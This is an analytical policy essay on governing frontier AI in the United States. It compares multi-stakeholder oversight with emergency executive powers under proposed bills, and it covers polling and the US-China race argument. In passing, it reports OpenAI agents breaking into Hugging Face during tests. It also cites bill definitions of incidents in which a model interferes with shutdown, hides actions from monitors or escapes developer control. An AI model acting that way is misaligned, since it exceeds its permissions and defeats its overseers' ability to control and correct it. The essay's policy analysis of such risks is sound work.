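A register informs outsiders but gives them no power. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want a supervisor inside each company, paid from a common fund, who could block very large training runs, releases of highly capable models and the use of agents outside a secure test environment. A contract could create this post quickly, but they think lasting oversight will need legislation, because a company could withdraw from a contract just when the supervisor wanted to stop something.

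Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. The paper presents its fifty historical precedents, from Roman tribunes to bank supervisors, as illustrations, not as proof that the design would work for AI.

Supporters of oversight by many parties say that outsiders can warn most AI companies but can't stop them. The US government did effectively stop one in June 2026, when its export restriction led Anthropic to shut down Fable. Supporters therefore also have to explain why the executive shouldn't be the only outsider with that power, and who should be able to refuse the executive.

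### A vote or a hearing

People use "multi-stakeholder" for arrangements that give participants very different amounts of power.

| Form | Who takes part | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Separated constitutional powers | Congress, the president and the courts | A vote or veto: Congress passes laws, the president can veto them, and courts can strike them down |
| Federalism | State legislatures and governors | The power to make their own laws, unless federal law displaces them |
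| Independent audit | Outside testers and accountants | A hearing, unless a law or contract lets them stop something |
| Public consultation | Anyone who responds | A hearing: for most major regulations, a US agency must answer significant comments, and a court can reject a rule if it doesn't |
| International forums | Governments, often with companies and civil society | Usually a vote for governments and a hearing for everyone else, on texts that seldom bind anyone |

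Workers and users have no direct vote in any of these, although they help elect the people who do. Tewari and Hickok, who support wide participation, acknowledge that international AI safety still relies mainly on commitments that countries and companies may ignore.

### How the internet's names are governed

The best-known working example is ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a Californian non-profit founded in 1998. It coordinates the system that turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a computer. The root zone, at the top of that system, is a public list of endings such as .com and .uk and the servers responsible for each.

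ICANN's board has sixteen voting directors. A nominating committee chooses eight, the groups that manage internet names and addresses choose six, a committee for individual users chooses one, and the chief executive holds the last seat. Governments have no voting director, but the board needs a 60% majority to reject advice they all agree on, which gives them influence close to that of a vote.

Until 2016, ICANN managed the root zone under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which approved each change. The department announced in 2014 that it would give up this role, on condition that no government or group of governments took its place. Working out the replacement took two and a half years. Four US states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016 with no noticeable change for internet users. Since then, five groups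 representing users, governments and the managers of names and addresses have been able to jointly reject ICANN's budget, remove directors or dismiss the whole board.

The history of .org shows that the type of participation matters. In 2019 ICANN asked for comments on ending its limits on .org prices. It received more than 3,000, nearly all opposed, and ended the limits anyway. That November a private equity firm announced a deal to buy the organisation that runs .org. California's attorney general, who has legal authority over the state's non-profits, including ICANN, urged it to reject the deal, and in 2020 it did.

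AI differs from internet naming in ways that make ICANN's model hard to copy. Network operators follow ICANN because they all benefit from using the same list of top-level domains, and one that left would mostly hurt its own customers. An AI company that abandons a safety agreement, however, may gain a lead over its rivals. The domain list is also public, but AI companies keep their models and many of their test results secret, so outsiders can't easily judge what they are overseeing. Only a few companies can afford the computing power to train frontier models, which gives each of them great influence over any shared body. That cost also creates an opportunity for oversight. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could refuse to supply developers that reject supervision.

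### What Americans tell pollsters

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and NORC. In the poll, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% said it was too slow.

That majority doesn't seem to depend on which answers a survey offers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in a February survey, 63% answered "too quickly" and 16% were not sure.

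*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five random-sample surveys. When Pew asked how people felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good. The share of positive answers varies greatly with the wording, but negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five surveys.

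In September, Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. Because the question said "potentially", people could say they were somewhat concerned while thinking the danger remote, so Roser should be more cautious about reading the 73% as believing that the risk is real.

Polls are less informative about who should govern AI. In a Fox News Poll (Balara, 2025), 28% of registered voters chose the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. These results offer little support for executive control, but the industry's first place also complicates the case for independent oversight. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked more narrowly whether "the federal government" or "state governments" should take the lead. The federal government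 got 52% and the states 15%, with 33% unsure. Neither survey reported shared control as an option, so neither measured support for it.

People also want more regulation than they expect to get. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 58% of Republicans. But in a poll that Fox News published in early 2026, 63% of voters lacked faith that the federal government could regulate it properly.

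The polls are more informative about priorities. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. That favours the public-safety framing, but a president could act on that priority as well as a legislature could.

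### Slowness, capture and blurred responsibility

Critics of oversight by many parties say the parties take too long to agree. In *How — and who — should govern AI?*, Polyakova argues that top-down regulation can't keep up with AI, and that AI outgrew the European Union's AI Act within two years. She proposes instead that companies build safeguards into their models, which would put neither a president nor a wider group in charge.

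Supporters can reply that a system with many overseers may be slow to approve an action but still able to stop one quickly. Before a rocket launch, for example, a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. This arrangement suits the release of a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards. It works badly when delay is dangerous, such as when hospitals need a new AI tool to defend against a cyberattack. Overseers can save some time by agreeing on rules in advance, as stock exchanges do when they set how far prices must fall before trading halts.

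Critics also worry that the richest participants will dominate. A large AI company can send lawyers to every hearing, while a small union may manage only one. Schiff notes the risk of "participation-washing", in which officials consult people to make a decision look legitimate. But he also reports research suggesting that decentralised institutions may be harder to capture, and a company can influence policy more easily if one office makes it. The objection is strongest against open consultation, where well-funded groups can outlast the others. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to limit the problem by proposing an independent body, which nobody has yet set up, to judge companies' answers. No contributor could supply more than 20% of its funds, and no company under judgement could have a seat on it.

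The decision register partly answers Hamilton's worry that shared decisions leave nobody to blame, because one named person decides while others challenge the decision. Overseers can still fail to act. The Swiss financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Naming individuals can also make them too cautious, as when surgeons refuse the sickest patients to protect their records. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge people on how they made a decision, whatever its outcome, but they accept that some failures won't be traceable to one person.

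## The case for executive power granted and limited by statute

Supporters of a third position want the executive to be able to stop a dangerous AI model, but only under an act of Congress that sets out when it may do so, what procedure it must follow and how the company can appeal. They agree with defenders of executive control that someone must be able to act within days, and with its critics that the president shouldn't write the rules alone.

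Supporters of a statute that grants and limits executive power think both of the other positions fail without one. A president who wants to stop a model today has to use a power that Congress granted for some other purpose. Companies then can't tell what standard they must meet, and the next president can drop the policy. Under multi-stakeholder oversight, an auditor, a hospital and a state official may all discover that a model is dangerous, but none of them can make its developer withdraw it nationwide within a week.

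The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, took this position in August 2026, after the Trump administration had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the restriction may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects that nobody outside the executive could check the decision. Under secret rules, officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. The article offers no evidence that either has happened. A written standard and published reasons would make such abuses harder to hide.

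### Why the president may need a new law

Under the major questions doctrine, courts won't find that an agency has power over a matter of vast economic and political significance unless Congress clearly granted it. The Supreme Court first relied on the doctrine by name in 2022, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, when it held that the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push the electricity industry from coal towards other sources.

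Deciding which frontier models may be sold would probably count as a major question too. If a president used the Defense Production Act to require approval before every release, a company could argue that Congress wrote the act in 1950 to secure industrial supplies and never mentioned licensing software. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, lists the Defense Production Act and the export rules among the most promising existing powers, but thinks a robust system for tracking and licensing models "would almost certainly require new legislation".

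Export controls are harder to challenge on this ground, because Congress clearly authorised them in 2018 and judges tend to defer to presidents on foreign affairs. It is also unclear how far the doctrine reaches into foreign affairs. In February 2026 the Court ruled that an emergency-powers statute did not let Trump impose tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, and a dissenting justice argued that it shouldn't apply to foreign affairs at all. Supporters of a new law also dislike export controls because the 2018 act exempts them from the main statute on judicial review of agencies. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but it can't challenge a decision just for being unreasonable.

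A new statute would answer the major questions objection but not the First Amendment one, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the president. Courts presume that a prior restraint, an official order forbidding speech in advance, is unconstitutional. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It nevertheless classifies limits on releasing open models, or on letting customers' software connect to a model, as prior restraints.

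Courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the government's export licensing of encryption code was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling. If judges treat a release as speech, the procedure for restricting it will matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed officials to hold back a film only briefly before a judge ruled, and required the censor to go to court and prove the case. Congress can write such safeguards into law.

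### What the proposals would allow

Two bipartisan bills from July 2026 would give the executive an emergency power over AI models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), on his website. The Center for American Progress calls both bills early attempts at the kind of law it wants.

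| | Center for American Progress | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A model that poses a risk to national security | An "imminent catastrophic risk" from developing, releasing or internally using a model | A "covered incident" that has already happened |
| **Who assesses** | The executive | The commerce secretary, after consulting an under secretary for AI security | The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
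| **Time limit** | Temporary, with no set number of days | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final order, renewable without limit | None |
| **Disclosure** | Mandatory | Final orders public, with redactions; all orders go to Congress within three days | A report to Congress, but no duty to publish the order |
| **Court review** | Yes | Final orders only, apart from constitutional claims | Any order, if the company files within 60 days |
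| **Congressional override** | Possibly | None | None |

The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

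An emergency under the act would unfold as follows:

1. The commerce secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary, who must share the evidence behind the order and show that it is adequate, then has 30 days to hold the hearing and rule.
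3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings.
4. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the judge suspends it.

The FRONTIER Act's weak point is the wait for a judge. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) notes that the two Anthropic models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June. Under the Act, the secretary could impose a shutdown of that length and lift it before any court had examined the evidence. This would be hard to reconcile with *Freedman* if courts decided that releasing a model is speech. However, the company could raise that argument immediately, because the bill lets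 it challenge the power's constitutionality at any time.

The act's main limit on the president is a clause that makes this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, "including the President", to restrict a model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block any other attempt. But the clause covers only restrictions made for that reason. Officials who restricted a model to keep it from a foreign rival, or because of a serious but not imminent danger, could argue that the clause didn't apply and that they could still use export controls. The Center for American Progress avoids this gap by asking for the same safeguards "regardless of the authority used".

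The AI Kill Switch Act has a narrower trigger. The homeland security secretary could act only after an incident, such as a model interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally killing at least ten people or causing $100 million in damage. This requirement guards against speculative shutdowns, but it also prevents the government from using the power on a new model that tests showed could help make a pathogen. The definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens within "structured testing." Since the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal tests, OpenAI could argue that the bill wouldn't cover the incident that prompted it. The government would probably reply that an attack on another company's systems fell outside the test.

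Neither bill lets Congress override an order, and an override would give it only limited control. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a measure that the president can veto. When both houses voted in 2019 to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. Congress would have more control if every order lapsed after a fixed period unless both houses voted to extend it.

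### Testing before an emergency

Officials need to know about an emergency before they can use emergency powers, so the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would report on their safety measures at least every six months, and would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Judging whether a model is adequately safe would be harder, because the act defines adequate safety as the model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, and two competent reviewers could easily disagree about whether they do.

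In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would intervene earlier, while companies are still building their models. He outlines five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and government control over the pace of frontier development. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reports that Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait.

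Others differ mainly over who should judge the danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI, much as they do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards for each level. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also favour constraints on development and release that independent auditors can check. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for consulting intelligence agencies on releases and for making any decision to block a model time-bound, reversible and as transparent as practicable.

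A plan that OpenAI published in June would have the law require testing but give the government no power to act on the results. The government would test each model before release but couldn't block it, and the developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that such a requirement is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity to keep up.

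### Congress after the November elections

Congress has passed neither bill. Parekh reports that Democrats won control of both houses in the November 2026 elections. Unless the outgoing Congress passes them before the new one takes over on 3 January 2027, the bills will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a law that limits the president's power over AI will need substantial Republican support.

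Members of both parties have already sponsored such limits, but the FRONTIER Act would also pre-empt new state rules on how developers disclose, audit and report catastrophic risks. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress, not the states, must control a technology so central to national security and foreign relations. Legislators who want states to be free to set stricter rules than Congress will find pre-emption harder to accept than the limits.

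Critics can reasonably say that a plan that depends on Congress may never happen. Its supporters are not much more optimistic about how fast Congress will act. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) quotes Trahan as saying that Congress is "struggling to keep up". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree.

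Supporters of this approach reply that Congress's slowness delays only the creation of the power. After that, officials can use it in days and update the technical rules themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, says one of the bill's main strengths is that it doesn't write today's safety standards into the statute. This is mostly true, but the bill does set the computing threshold, which officials could only raise. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress will have to act again.

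### Whether the law would favour large companies

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, Trump's adviser, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. A large company may welcome expensive rules because its smaller rivals can't afford to follow them, and a compulsory wait would also stop competitors from overtaking Anthropic while it waited. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

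Amodei can point out that Anthropic has accepted delays that its rivals haven't. Besides the 14-day wait, it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, Parekh reports. That is some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but a company can sincerely support a rule that also helps it. Its voluntary wait is also far shorter than the one it wants the law to impose on everyone.

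The charge of regulatory capture is easier to test by reading a bill than by judging motives. The FRONTIER Act's verification duty would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so it would fall on the largest companies and spare start-ups. A more serious risk of capture is that developers would choose and pay the organisations that assess them. The bill tries to limit this risk by setting conflict-of-interest rules and letting the government revoke licences. Capture is also possible without a statute, since companies can privately lobby the White House over a confidential review.

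### Whether officials would abuse the power

The "catch" in Lieu and Moran's bill, according to The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*, is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. People who distrust the president have an obvious reason not to give him clearer legal power. Supporters of legislation reply that he is already using the power, so the realistic choice is whether to limit it.

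That reply is strong only if the limits work. A statute would remove the legal doubt that may now make officials hesitate, and future presidents would inherit the power. Judges often defer to the government's findings about security. Few companies would defy even a doubtful order under the FRONTIER Act, because violating one could cost $10 million a day and wilful offenders could go to prison for up to ten years. The AI Kill Switch Act is riskier still, since its orders never expire and a company's appeal fails if the secretary doesn't answer it within five days.

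Making orders lapse unless Congress extends them would protect against abuse better than either bill now does. But a deadlocked Congress could then let a dangerous model back onto the market.

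## Does rivalry with China require executive control?

Any proposal to test, audit or delay AI models soon meets the objection that China won't wait, which has already shaped policy. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that Trump put off an early version of his order on pre-release review because he didn't want to threaten America's lead, and a few weeks later issued a slimmer one that ruled out mandatory licensing.

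The full argument has five steps:

1. The United States and China are racing to build the most capable AI.
2. The winner will gain a lasting advantage.
3. Oversight costs American developers time.
4. The lost time is enough to decide who wins.
5. The executive is best placed to avoid the loss.

The first four steps, if true, count against slow rules no matter who writes them. Only the fifth is about the executive.

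### Whether there is one race

*Two Loops*, a March 2026 research paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes the two countries as "locked in a contest" over AI that will shape the balance of power for decades, but finds that they have "divergent national strategies". Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House committee on competition with China, says Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, research and government rather than to build artificial general intelligence. He adds that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for attack and defence, so the rivalry is real even if the two governments have different goals.

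A month could matter in a contest to build the best model first. It matters much less in a contest to put AI to work in factories and armies, which takes years and depends on electricity, training and whether people trust the systems. The race argument holds only if the first contest is the important one. Beijing's stated aims are only moderate evidence that it isn't, since governments can change or conceal their aims.

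### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. By that measure, American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI and now CAISSI, estimated in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* that this leading Chinese model was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put China's lag at roughly six months in January.

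By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports that the gap "has effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March (quoted in Business Today, 2026). The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a follower can score nearly as well as the leader and still need months to catch up, particularly on a test where all the top models score alike.

The commentator scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that even an estimate of China's lag in months depends on the method. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model's score seldom matches an American one's exactly. Suppose a Chinese model scores 148 in December, and American models scored 147 in April and 151 in August. China is eight months behind the April model and four months behind the August model. A straight line between the two American scores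 reaches 148 in May, which makes the lag seven months.

The gap also varies by ability. When the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, analysts thought it could narrow the gap to "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Days later, American and British government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A general benchmark may therefore understate the American lead in the abilities that worry security officials most.

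None of these figures shows that a lead turns into a lasting advantage. So far the United States has stayed ahead, but it hasn't kept any advance to itself. OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive one four months later. The second step of the argument would look much stronger if AI systems came to do most AI research, because the leader's models would then help it pull further ahead. Epoch AI finds that the pace of progress more than doubled when reasoning models arrived and has been steady since. That is not yet the pattern of a runaway lead, although another such jump could produce one if it were kept secret for long enough.

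### Chips, smuggling and distillation

America's largest advantage is in computing power. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country is close to the United States in building data centres or producing chips. Export controls are meant to preserve that advantage, but the government has also loosened them. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese AI firms and Beijing held up the deal. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not being shipped in September.

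Those approvals are hard to reconcile with the claim that America cannot spare a month for safety testing. If the chips had arrived, they would have eased Chinese developers' main shortage. Defenders of the sales reply that Chinese firms that depend on Nvidia have less reason to build an alternative. Some Chinese commentators share this premise. Asia Times describes a consensus among them that more American curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

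Smugglers get around the controls altogether. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it. According to PBS News, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

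Distillation erodes America's lead without any transfer of chips. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans that July, according to Reuters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

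China's defence is partly right. Developers everywhere distil models, usually their own, and the practice is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, also sees a double standard. About a week before the agencies' warning, the Justice Department argued in OpenAI's copyright case that training on other people's writing is fair use, and that a stricter rule would help foreign adversaries. But a government can object to distillation on security grounds even if its view of copyright is inconsistent. A bigger problem for the race argument is that distillation works best on models that companies have already released, so releasing models faster lets rivals copy them sooner.

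### What a 30-day review would cost

Suppose the government takes 30 days to review each new American frontier model, and American models lead Chinese ones by seven months, which is Epoch's average. Suppose also that an American company finishes a better model every four months, while its Chinese rival keeps to its own schedule and faces no review.

If a month-long review delays only a model's release, the company can keep using the model internally and start training the next one on time. Each model reaches the public a month late, but the delays don't add up. If development also has to stop during the review, each review delays all later models by another month.

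| | Lead after 1 model | After 3 models | After 7 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Release waits, development continues | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Development stops for each review | 6 months | 4 months | None |

Stopping development would eliminate the whole lead in about three years. Delaying releases by 30 days would shorten the public lead by a single month in total, and would not shorten the lead in the systems that American developers and agencies hold internally. The loss in capability would also be small. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so 30 days amounts to a little over one point, compared with a difference of about eight points between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

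The example leaves out effects in both directions. A company that releases its model late also earns money from it later and learns later how customers use it, which may slow its next model slightly. Reviews can also overrun, and if the lead were only weeks, even a delay in release would matter. But a rival that relies on distillation has to wait for the release too, so it would also lose some time.

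This comparison shows that people who invoke China should say which kind of delay they mean. Amodei's proposed wait before a company uses a new model for AI research would deliberately slow development. Companies could still do research with their older models, so they would lose less than the full 60 to 90 days each time. But repeated waits would add up, and the race argument is much stronger against his plan than against a review before release.

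### Whether removing rules makes a country safer

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, challenges the premise that a government gains security by giving up safety oversight for speed. Abiri doesn't dispute that the countries are competing, but he argues that each country racing ahead this way would leave all of them more vulnerable.

Abiri says the bargain depends on three assumptions, and he disputes each. The first is that speed produces a durable lead, which he rejects because the gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The second is that oversight slows innovation a lot. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors, and cites research that found environmental regulation had generally small effects on competitiveness. The third is that a faster country is a safer one. He argues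 that in the near term, deregulation leaves cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation unchecked. Later, he says, it removes barriers to biological weapons, such as screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and in the long run it encourages developers to build systems that nobody can control.

The evidence for the first two replies is weaker than his confidence suggests. The figures of nine and two percent come from a website where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, which is a poor measure of skill at cyberattacks or weapons research. Epoch's average lag of seven months is a better measure, and that lag has not disappeared. Car factories and power stations are also weak comparisons for an industry that replaces its products several times a year.

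A defender of racing has a stronger answer than either of those, which is that an American president controls only one of the racers. Abiri shows that everyone would be better off if nobody raced without rules, and writes that the only way to win is "not to play". But that is poor advice for the United States if China hasn't agreed to stop, because the dangerous models will still be built, and the country that builds them may be less careful.

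That answer succeeds against rules whose benefits depend on what China does, such as a long halt in development, but not against safeguards that protect a country whatever its rival does. Screening DNA orders makes an attack on Americans harder even if China screens nothing. Guarding a model's weights against theft and finding flaws before an adversary can exploit them both preserve the lead. Much of what the public-safety side asks for is of this kind, so the race is no reason to give it up.

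### A rivalry with limits

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that the United States and China are rivals but reject an unlimited race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that if either government came close to building AI powerful enough to dominate the other, or risked losing control of such a system, the other would sabotage the project.

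Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A worried state would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a rival's training runs. If those failed, it could attack a data centre's power supply, and finally the building. Because each side can expect this, neither gains much by trying to dominate. They want the American and Chinese governments to make the stand-off more stable by spelling out how they would escalate, keeping large data centres away from cities and sharing more information about their projects. They also propose tracking chips and securing model weights to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and making more chips in America so that it doesn't depend on Taiwan.

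If they are right, the second step of the race argument fails, since a country close to a decisive win would be attacked before it got there. But deterrence works only if each side can see what the other is doing. Spy satellites can find a missile silo or a large data centre, but not a better algorithm. Nobody has defined the point at which ordinary progress becomes a bid for dominance, and a government that guesses wrong could start a war over a commercial training run. Sabotage may also just delay a project that has backup copies elsewhere.

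The proposal gives the executive a large role, because a president would have to order or threaten the sabotage, but it gives the president much less reason to control domestic rules. If either country wanted inspectors inside the other's data centres, American companies would have to open theirs, and Congress would probably have to require them to.

### What the executive can protect

The fifth step is most convincing when it concerns theft and smuggling. Customs agents, export licensing officers and counterintelligence services all work for the president, and they need secrecy and speed to catch a smuggling ring or a spy. But even when it controls exports, the executive is already acting under a statute that Congress wrote.

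Executive control can also reduce the United States' lead. Axios reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against "overreliance on certain models" after the US government suddenly restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Leicht thought Chinese models would become an attractive backup for some uses. Foreign customers can't plan for decisions they can't foresee, so a published standard would reassure them more than a fast decision would. This is a reason to prefer law to executive discretion.

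### What Trump and Xi put in writing

Cooperation between the rivals would further weaken the race argument, but Trump and Xi Jinping signed nothing when they discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. On the day of their September summit in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

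The White House nevertheless published a fact sheet the next night with two AI commitments, which the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. The countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They had also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it's unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

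Beijing did not immediately comment on the American fact sheet, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In China's account of the talks, as described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Both written accounts mention dialogue, but they have little else in common. About a week after the summit, Trump publicly rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

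In November the leaders met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that someone switched the system on. Biden and Xi made a narrower promise in November 2024, but it was put in writing. According to the White House summary of their meeting, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

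### Negotiating alone

Talks with China about AI seem to favour a strong executive. Two leaders can reach an agreement much faster than a legislature can, and a president can discuss classified threats with a rival in private. Simple arrangements, such as a channel for AI incidents, may not need the legislature at all. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a similar channel, their crisis hotline, in June 1963 through a short memorandum that needed no Senate vote.

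More demanding agreements have usually needed broader political support. Later in 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it is still in force. President Obama did not submit the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and President Trump left it in 2018. Chinese negotiators therefore have good reason to discount any promise backed only by one president.

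A legislature can strengthen a negotiator's position. A president who needs the Senate's approval can credibly refuse a concession by saying that the Senate would reject it. But a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and few agreements with China would get that many. Defenders of executive deals can fairly argue that the realistic alternative to a fragile agreement is often no agreement.

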